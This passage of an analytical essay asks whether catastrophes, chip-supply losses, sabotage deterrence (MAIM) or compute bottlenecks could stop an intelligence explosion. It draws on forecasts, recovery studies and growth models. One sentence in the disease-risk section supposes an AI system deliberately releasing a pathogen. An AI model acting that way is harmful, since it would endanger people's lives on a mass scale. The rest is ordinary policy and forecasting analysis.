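Ten million deaths in so short a war would be horrific and unprecedented, but they would amount to about 0.1 percent of the people now alive. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed spread the risk fairly evenly over five possible conflicts, including India with Pakistan and Israel with Iran. Either of those wars could reach the threshold of ten million deaths without damaging a chip factory in Taiwan or a data center in Texas.

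Past catastrophes that killed millions of people did not stop research. The Second World War killed around 80 million people, roughly 3 percent of humanity, and British and American engineers built some of the first electronic computers to help fight it. Covid-19 killed well under 1 percent, and AI research continued through the pandemic.

A catastrophe is a defeater only if it stops AI research, and to delay an intelligence explosion past Chalmers's deadlines it must do so for decades. The figures in the table are therefore upper bounds on the chance that mass death defeats an intelligence explosion. If, purely for illustration, one in five of the nuclear wars in the experts' forecast stopped AI research for that long, their 11 percent would fall to 2.4 percent. The true proportion depends on how quickly the survivors could recover.

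Extinction forecasts are a better guide to how likely a catastrophe is to prevent an intelligence explosion permanently. The biological-risk experts' forecast of a 1.01 percent chance of extinction by disease by 2100 works out to about 0.013 percent a year. Even at the slow rate for transformative AI, a 2 percent chance of arrival each year, the chance that extinction by disease comes first is only about 0.6 percent. Using the superforecasters' figure, it is less than 1 in 10,000.

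The bound does not cover a war that wrecks the chip industry but kills fewer than 10 million people, because these forecasts would not count it. Such a war could set AI back further than many deadlier disasters.

### Does AI progress itself make catastrophe more likely?

The formula treats the two rates as independent, which they probably are not. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead from AI has a reason to attack before that happens. Participants in the nuclear study who were more worried about war often mentioned new military technologies.

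The link to disease is more direct. Most of the tournament's teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesize or alter, which would let more people create a dangerous one. Several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defense, though the same technology should also speed up vaccine development, and most forecasters expected vaccines to improve. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen both lethal and contagious enough to cause a catastrophe. Williams also noticed that the experts gave higher overall estimates than the superforecasters, but similar ones for particular routes such as laboratory escapes and bioweapons. The experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

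The estimates already include part of this, because the tournament asked forecasters to take everything into account. But they made those estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT, when few people expected AI to advance as quickly as it has. If transformative AI arrives on the AI Futures Project's schedule, the forecasters' catastrophe rates may be too low for the years just before it.

When transformative AI is close, a higher annual risk of catastrophe has little time to accumulate. Suppose rapid AI progress raises that risk from the nuclear experts' 0.25 percent to 2.5 percent. If AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that catastrophe comes first rises from 0.6 to about 6 percent, so AI would still probably arrive first.

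Dependence matters more when one event both raises the danger and delays AI. The median expert in the nuclear study put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. An invasion could also interrupt the supply of advanced chips. If it doubled the catastrophe rate from 0.25 to 0.5 percent and cut the AI rate from 2 to 1 percent, the chance that catastrophe comes first would rise from 11 to 33 percent. The experts' 5 percent forecast already accounts for a possible invasion, so the 33 percent figure applies only if an invasion happens and should not be added to the earlier one.

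### Prinz's argument from simulation

Jesse Prinz, as Chalmers summarizes him, argues that if an intelligence explosion is likely, we will probably be destroyed before we reach AI++. He builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns civilizations able to run detailed simulations of worlds with conscious inhabitants. If an explosion is likely, Prinz reasons, one has probably happened already. The resulting superintelligent beings would have created far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would not want us to reach AI++ and become a threat, so they will probably destroy us first. On this view, a stronger case for intelligence explosions in general makes our own less likely.

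Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but rejects its last step. He expects that superintelligent researchers would run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them going overnight and collect statistics at the end, without watching most of them. The main danger to the creators is that something might leak out of a simulation. That danger is greatest when someone observes the simulation, and the creators may have ways to prevent leaks. If we live in one of the many unobserved simulations, they have little reason to fear us.

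This answers the worry about self-defense, but creators might also stop a simulation to save money. A world full of AI++ could need far more computing power than one without it, and an automatic spending limit would end the run whether or not anyone was observing it. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* considers other possible triggers for ending our universe, including experiments designed to detect the simulators. Bostrom had earlier ranked shutdown as the third most probable cause of human extinction.

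Even if we accept that we are simulated, we cannot get a value for c from any of this. We would need to know the yearly rate at which simulators shut down worlds like ours, and we have no evidence about their budgets or fears.

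## Would AI research recover after a global catastrophe?

The effect of a catastrophe on AI research depends mostly on what survives it. If everyone dies, research ends, unless self-sufficient AI systems survive. If people survive but industry collapses everywhere, research stops until their descendants rebuild it, which could take centuries or millennia. If some industrial countries survive, even badly damaged, they would still have power stations, universities and engineers, and could probably resume research within years or decades.

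Extinction would require an extremely deadly catastrophe. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people. Even if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 survivors, she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. Small groups in different parts of the world would face different weather, diseases and food supplies, so a disaster that wiped out one would usually spare others. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the 800th power, or about 1 in 3,000. A nuclear winter would raise that chance by making their fates less independent. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not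 somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, for more than six months. Experts disagree about how many deaths that would take. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks losing half the population or less could be enough, because industries everywhere depend on global trade. Rodriguez and most of the experts she consulted expect that some regions would keep their systems running. AI research could stop even in those regions, because they might have no means of making advanced chips.

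### What AI research needs

AI research needs trained people, and many kinds of expert are common enough that some would survive. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that even if 99 percent of people died, many chemists with doctorates would remain. She would expect to lose critical occupations for certain only when deaths approach 99.99 percent. But some of the skills behind AI are much rarer than chemistry. If 5,000 engineers understand some step in chipmaking and survival is random, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people leaves about 50 of them, scattered over several continents. One that kills 99.99 percent probably leaves none. Survival might not be random, because these engineers cluster around a few industrial centers that an enemy might attack.

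Skills also decay when few people learn them. Most students end up worse than their teacher, and a small group may include no student who does better, so the skill gets worse with each generation. People on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, even though they needed canoes to leave the islands. If AI research stops for longer than a working life, much of what researchers know from experience will disappear.

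Written knowledge would survive better. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. In the interview she spoke more cautiously of dozens or hundreds of surviving libraries, but even that would be enough to preserve mathematics, physics and the basics of computing. Recent AI research is more fragile because most of it exists only in digital form, and companies keep many details of training and chipmaking secret.

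Model weights, the numbers that training sets inside an AI model, are useless without a computer. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, as much as two million one-megabyte books, so nobody would preserve it on paper. Many people have copies of openly published models, and some copies would survive almost any catastrophe at first. But storage drives fail within years or decades, so someone would have to keep copying the files onto working equipment. While the equipment lasted, an AI model on a surviving computer could help people rebuild, and might be more useful for learning than most libraries.

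Electricity is fairly easy to produce in small amounts. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators, and researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That averages about 5.7 kilowatts, roughly half of what one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, can draw. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 175,000 such windmills.

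Research also needs surplus wealth. In pre-industrial societies, 50 to 80 percent of people worked in farming. Rodriguez expects that once survivors relearned crop rotation, fertilizers and simple machinery, one farmer could support five other people. That would free plenty of labor, but a recovering society would need most of it for housing, medicine and transport before it could spare thousands of people to train AI models.

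### Why advanced chips would probably come last

After a global catastrophe, survivors would need almost the whole supply chain at once to resume making advanced chips. Most of the factories that produce the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Each machine has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, including mirrors that very few firms could make. A factory that can't replace its mirrors stops when they wear out. Chip factories also need extremely pure water, silicon and chemicals, and their equipment needs chips to run.

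A large population has to share the cost of making the most advanced chips. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, which cannot make these chips by itself even with its industry intact.

Rodriguez points out that people can rebuild many technologies in small steps. A crude kiln can fire bricks for a better kiln, and a machinist in the 1980s built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Surviving objects can save even more time. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries to develop, but anyone who finds one can use it to make more. Advanced chips also came from small steps, but many more of them. People who found a surviving chip would know that it could be made, but the chip wouldn't teach them how. Rodriguez found one Cold War case in which a country couldn't reproduce a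 missile technology even after its spies obtained the design.

For many purposes, survivors could use simpler technology. As Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris, they could harvest crops with hand tools if nobody could build a combine. Older chips are a much poorer substitute in AI research. A good personal computer from 1999 could perform about two billion operations a second, and an H100 can perform about a thousand trillion. A day's work for one H100 would take the older computer more than 1,300 years. Better algorithms could close some of this gap, but researchers find them partly by running experiments, which also need chips.

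AI research would therefore probably recover later than industry, and most published estimates of recovery are about industry.

### What past recoveries show

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population took two centuries to recover, yet the plague did little to hold back European technology. Hiroshima lost about 140,000 people, and about 90 percent of its buildings were destroyed or damaged, but trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade. The philosopher William MacAskill uses both examples in his book *What We Owe the Future*. According to a summary of his chapter by the video channel A Happier World, he thinks humanity would probably recover even from losing 99 percent of its people, though it could take centuries.

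Hiroshima recovered with help from the rest of Japan, so it is a good guide to recovery when the surrounding country survives, but a much weaker guide to recovery from a worldwide collapse. Rome did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after its decline, even though it benefited from discoveries made elsewhere. No event in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so there is no precedent for the catastrophes most relevant to this question.

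Recovery from a catastrophe can be much faster if other countries survive with their technology intact. China's share of workers in farming fell from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years because it could use technology that other countries already had. The collapse researcher Florian Jehn (2024) contrasts this with the roughly 500 years the shift originally took, and thinks recovery from a global collapse would be closer to the slower pace.

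### How long would a full recovery take?

Jehn adds up how long three historical steps took. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years in the Near East. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years, according to data on 23 regions. Going from there to modern industry took about 500 years, judging by the share of the workforce in agriculture, which began to fall around 1500. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

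These figures assume favorable conditions at every step and leave out any wait before a step begins. People lived for about 200,000 years, for example, before any of them took up farming. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, but considers anything beyond that "quite uncertain".

Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, accounts for how long recovery would take. She too starts with survivors who have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows, because people invented it independently in several places after the last ice age. Industrialization is harder to judge because it has happened only once. If Britain's industrial revolution came about when we should have expected, she puts the average wait for another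 at 10,000 years. If it had only a 10 percent chance of happening so early, the average is about 90,000 years.

She then adjusts for how survivors' circumstances would differ from those of the first farmers:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
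| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values, including the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

These factors multiply to make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The 10,000 years become 100 to 3,700, and the 90,000 become 1,000 to 33,000.

Most of the minimum speedup in Rodriguez's estimate comes from institutions and values, a part she calls very speculative. Without that part, the combined effect ranges from about 0.5 to 9 times the original speed, so industrialization could take nearly twice as long as it did the first time. Her final ranges are also too narrow, because they cover only the average wait. In her model, 5 percent of waits last more than three times the average, so an average of 3,700 years would mean a 5 percent chance of waiting more than 11,000.

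Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it with a warning that parts are probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder.

### Could recovery fail altogether?

Rodriguez's draft estimates a 97 to 99.99 percent chance that humanity would recover before natural extinction, based on the rate of 1 in 870,000 a year mentioned earlier. This assumes that survivors would eventually industrialize if they lived long enough, so it leaves out the chance that something would permanently prevent them from doing so.

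A shortage of fuel is the most obvious possible obstacle to recovery. Early industry ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. MacAskill worries that if accessible coal runs out, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize. Rodriguez replies that a lot of coal remains near the surface. In 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal from wood could replace some coal, and water and wind could supply power. This is a good reply if the collapse happens soon, but a weaker one if it happens after another century of mining.

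It is also a weaker reply to repeated collapses. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but doubts there are enough for many attempts. Natural extinction would be a smaller problem than a possible shortage of cheap fuel, because ten recoveries of 5,000 years each would carry only about a 6 percent risk of extinction.

Population could be another obstacle, because a small population would have trouble supporting a chip industry. Recovering from a 90 percent loss would take about a century at 2.2 percent growth a year, the fastest the world has seen. Survivors might not have that many children, and birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady.

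### Which deadlines would AI research miss?

The table compares these recovery times with the forecast that AI++ will come, without the qualifier "absent defeaters". It takes the other premises of Chalmers's argument as given.

| What survives | Likely interruption | AI++ within centuries? | AI++ eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people, and no AI that can sustain itself | Permanent | No | No |
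| Small groups without farming or industry | About 5,000 years (Jehn) or 100 to 33,000 (Rodriguez) | Probably not | Probably |
| Pre-industrial farming societies | About 500 years (Jehn) | Possibly | Probably |
| Some industrial countries | Years to decades | Probably | Almost certainly |

Muehlhauser's limit of two centuries for the whole path is stricter, and a return to pre-industrial farming would almost certainly make the path take longer than that. The timing of the catastrophe also matters, because if human-level AI already exists when industry collapses, Chalmers's second premise allows only decades for AI+ to follow. Even Rodriguez's most optimistic figure of 100 years is then too long.

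A catastrophe defeats the undated forecast only if it meets the persistence requirement. It would do so if people died out, never rebuilt, or rebuilt societies that kept collapsing before they reached AI+.

### War and changed values

Countries that survive a catastrophe may still be fighting, and a government that sees AI as a weapon might give it more money than before. If a war halved a country's output but the government raised AI's share of it from 2 to 8 percent, spending on AI would double. The extra money would help only if there were chips to buy, and war tends to cut countries off from foreign suppliers. Hunger would also limit such spending. Rodriguez notes that wars in Europe seem to have subsided somewhat during the Black Death, and she expects desperate people to turn from fighting to producing food.

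A recovered society might also have different goals. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks permanent collapse is unlikely but possible. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. A regime might build AI only to control its subjects, or forbid it as a threat to its rulers.

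Survivors might turn against technology, especially if it caused the disaster. Rodriguez doubts this would prevent recovery, because every group would have to keep rejecting technology for centuries. She also thinks forcing everyone to comply would take advanced weapons and surveillance, which survivors would lack. Her argument is weaker for a ban on AI alone, because people could give up AI and keep tractors, antibiotics and electric light. Also, by the time anyone could build advanced AI again, governments would have recovered much of the technology needed to enforce a ban.

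Competition could still weaken such a ban. Japan's rulers resisted foreign technology for centuries, until an American fleet forced them to open the country to trade. Japan then modernized quickly, sending people to Europe to study its industries and bring home machines to take apart. After a worldwide collapse, the first country to rebuild advanced computers could put similar pressure on its neighbors.

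## How far would losing chips or data centers in a war set AI back?

A war can cut AI developers off from new chips while leaving most people alive and most industry running. Research could continue without waiting for civilization to rebuild, because the engineers, the power stations and many of the computers would remain. The delay would depend on how much compute survived, how quickly manufacturers could replace the rest, and how much of the loss better algorithms could offset.

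### What a war over Taiwan would interrupt

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do an AI model's calculations, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to an annual AI report that the Taipei Times (2026) summarizes. The American government wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, a goal that Taiwan calls impossible. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but the Stimson Center still expects Taiwan to make most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

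Other companies could replace some of the lost production. Intel and Samsung both released products with 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic chip production in 2025. If plants outside Taiwan make roughly a tenth of the total, governments could in principle cover most of AI's 2025 needs by switching those plants from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. But designers would first have to adapt their chips to another manufacturer's process. The same four companies also used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to logic, and much of that packaging is done in Taiwan.

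A blockade could stop Taiwan's factories without damaging them, because the island imports all its coal and liquefied natural gas. Its gas reserve would last only 12 days, compared with 140 for crude oil, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (*The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*). Taiwan would then have to choose whether electricity goes to homes and hospitals or to chip plants, as the think tank FDD (2025) points out.

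CSIS's *Lights Out?* used 26 war games to study a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It concluded that the island's electricity production might fall to 20 percent of its earlier level, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity* (2025). Taiwan could limit the damage by holding larger fuel reserves or reopening the nuclear plant it closed in May 2025. Ships could also unload in Japan, where vessels willing to run the blockade would pick up the cargo, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

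A blockade leaves the factories standing, and they can restart once fuel and materials arrive. An invasion could destroy them or scatter the engineers who run them. Even undamaged factories would eventually stop if foreign suppliers refused to send parts. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the estimated chance of an invasion by 2030 is 25 percent, five times the experts' figure for 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. A loss of chips is therefore a much more likely defeater than mass death, though a weaker one.

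### What the Iran war did to chip supply

The United States and Israel's 2026 war with Iran tested the supply chain less severely. Qatar produces about 30 percent of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling. Iran attacked one of Qatar's gas plants, and the war all but closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The resulting helium shortage was still going on seven months later, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

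Early in the war, Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* described several other dangers. The Gulf also supplies bromine for chipmaking, and Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on its fuel. Gulf investment funds had probably put billions of dollars into American AI companies, and three Gulf states were reviewing their investments. Inflation could push up interest rates and make it harder for AI companies to borrow. Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

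But chip production continued. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, even though China had temporarily banned exports (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers could also afford to pay more than other buyers. An expert told Scientific American that nobody would shut a chip factory because the price of helium had doubled. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing, though one American chipmaker said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

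TSMC made a record profit in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to strong demand for AI. Its dollar revenue rose 41 percent from a year earlier, and 郑 reports that the company planned to invest $60 to $64 billion over the year. These results make a serious interruption unlikely, though the war could still have done some harm, since scarcity can raise prices and TSMC might otherwise have made even more chips.

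The war is only weak evidence about what would happen if Taiwan's factories stopped. Chipmakers lost less than a third of the supply of one material, and they could outbid users with less urgent needs for what remained. If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI companies would lose most of the world's supply of the chips they use, and they would mainly be bidding against each other for what was left.

Several smaller shortages could also combine. 권 (2026) reported on December 1, in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*, that Chinese export controls on germanium, gallium and yttrium are straining suppliers of chipmaking equipment, and that a lack of germanium parts has disrupted production of the lasers that chip factories use.

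### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government might also attack a rival's AI projects. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on that threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The threat is meant to keep states from racing for that control, so that no attack is needed.

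The three predicted that states will behave this way because a rival with superintelligence could threaten their survival. They also recommended that governments make the arrangement more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that the right measures could turn an impulse toward sabotage into a framework for deterrence.

Critics doubt that the threat is believable. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that the point at which a state should attack is unclear and hard to monitor. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas AI research can speed up gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies a war. AI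 Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the related point that it is hard to know how far a rival has got.

Vague limits can still deter, though. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and the uncertainty makes it more cautious. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

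China might not need to attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal American models to stay close behind, and that it could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate. Both would make American superintelligence less threatening to China.

Delaney splits the prediction into three steps for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or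 more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of a delay that long. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down, which could lead to a much longer delay.

### How long would AI take to recover its compute?

MAIM is a threat to stop a project, so its strength depends partly on how much time the victim would lose in an attack. In July 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of this delay for the United States and China. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method needs half as much compute for the same result, the effective compute of the same chips doubles.

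The researcher first set the amount of effective compute that superintelligence would require. The researcher then used a forecast of global compute and estimates of each country's share to project the hardware each country would have at each date. A model from the AI Futures Project gave the pace of algorithmic progress that would result from this hardware. Finally, the researcher removed some of the compute and calculated how much later each country would reach the target.

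| What the country loses | Delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Most of its existing compute, once | Very small |
| Much of its future chip supply | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but shrinking as superintelligence approaches |
| Both at once | A similar peak, but the effect lasts longer |
| Both, with most new compute destroyed as it arrives | Much longer than from a single attack |

The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay would be at most three years in every scenario. Even a five-year delay would fit within the decades that Chalmers allows for each step from AI to AI++.

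The delays are short partly because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to the report that the Taipei Times summarizes. If a country's compute were growing at that pace and it lost nine-tenths of its chips but still received all the new ones it expected, it would regain its old total in between six and seven months. It would be about three months behind its original schedule a year after the attack, and about one month behind after two years.

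A government could also pool the compute that survives. In the model, it gives 90 percent of this to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. Suppose that company starts with a fifth of the country's compute and spends 37 percent of its share on serving customers, as in the model, leaving about 13 percent of the country's compute for its research. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's compute and the government pools the rest, the company gets 18 percent of the original total, more than it used for research before the attack. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on existing compute and chip supply, and it can even speed up the leading company if the attack hits only supply.

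Algorithms would also keep improving after a data center was destroyed, because researchers would retain what they had learned and could keep experimenting on the remaining computers. If AI systems were already doing much of the research, algorithms might improve fast enough to make up for a large loss of hardware.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The model assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centers as planned. Private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy is likely to destroy. If the government didn't pay instead, the replacement chips would arrive late or not at all, and the delay to AI progress would be longer.

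Fast algorithmic progress is just as important to the result. The researcher assumes that an intelligence explosion is under way near the end and that improvements work equally well at every scale of compute. If developing new methods depends heavily on large experiments, losing hardware would slow progress much more.

The attacks in the model also destroy only compute and the means of making it. A real war could kill researchers, cut off electricity or ruin the economy that pays for AI. For these reasons, the estimate of one to five years is a better guide to a limited attack than to a long war between great powers.

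The benefit from pooling may be overstated, however, because a government that expected superintelligence soon might pool its compute even in peacetime. The original schedule would then already include pooling, so pooling could not make up for compute lost in an attack.

### Why the timing of a supply loss matters

Stopping chip production would set AI back more if superintelligence were still many years away, because developers would not yet have nearly all the compute they need. Shortly before superintelligence arrives, most of the necessary chips are already in data centers.

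Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithms become three times as efficient each year (a round number for illustration), and a war stops all new chips for five years while existing ones keep working. If superintelligence was three months away when the war stopped new chips, it arrives about three months late. If it was a year away, it arrives about 13 months late. If it was ten years away and compute then resumes its old growth rate, the delay is about two years and seven months, roughly half the length of the interruption, because algorithms improved throughout.

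Attacking a rival's chip supply therefore works best before anyone has seen very powerful AI, but few leaders would risk a war over AI that early. By the time the danger is obvious, the rival already has most of the compute it needs. China would also hurt itself by stopping production in Taiwan, since its own AI companies still rely partly on imported and smuggled chips.

### One attack or a continuing campaign?

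New chips gradually reduce the shortfall in computing power after a single attack, but a continuing campaign can keep it from closing. If damage to factories prevents 90 percent of planned chips from being made, and further attacks destroy 90 percent of those that reach data centers, only 1 percent of the planned additions survive. Each further loss also does more harm than the last, because a project can cut its least useful experiments first but eventually has to cut essential ones.

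But the attacker would have to keep fighting for years against a country that might have nuclear weapons, and a ceasefire or better defenses would let the chips through again. Research on the remaining compute would keep reducing the amount needed for superintelligence, so the attacker would have to destroy a growing share of the rival's hardware to hold it back.

The threat of attack might last longer than a campaign of attacks, since nobody has to fight while the threat works. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence is likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making AI projects harder to stop. Delaney thinks its stability would depend on whether each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing ahead. To prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, the threat would have to remain credible through every change of government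 and every advance in computing.

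## Can a shortage of compute stop an explosion that has begun?

Compute can also run short without a war, if AI research speeds up faster than factories can make chips. Once AI systems can do a human researcher's work, a company can copy them as often as it likes, but they need chips to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them may have to wait to run their tests. According to the compute bottleneck objection, progress would then stall, however many able and willing AI researchers there were.

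Thorstad gives a general version of this objection, in which a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If a tenth of the time in a research project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, the project finishes only ten times faster even if AI does everything else instantly.

Running copies of an AI researcher takes chips too, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it between the copies and their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff et al., *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

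### Complements and substitutes

The objection assumes that compute and research labor are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. That isn't obvious, because they might be substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other. Researchers with more time to think might choose better experiments, or test an idea on a small model instead of a large one. But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so somebody may eventually have to test it on a large one.

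Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula with a constant elasticity to AI research:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. Compute and labor are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

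With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). If compute and labor both start at 1, research effort is also 1. Ten times the labor raises effort to about 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2. An elasticity above 1 removes this cap, as the table shows for the same starting point.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
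|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No cap |

Compute and labor can therefore be complements without compute soon becoming a bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.8, research could still become sixteen times faster before reaching the cap, and the cap rises in proportion to compute.

A cap on research effort limits the speed of progress but does not stop it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

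dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If F has a cap, growth is explosive only when φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves. If φ is 0.5, algorithms improve roughly with the square of time. That is too slow for an explosion, but the algorithms never stop getting better.

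If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible but describe the evidence as mixed.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 41 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5.

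Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They combined estimates of staff numbers and training compute with wages and the rental price of chips. They then analyzed the data in two ways:

- Counting compute in operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.
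- Counting compute in experiments near the size of the leading models, they found an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

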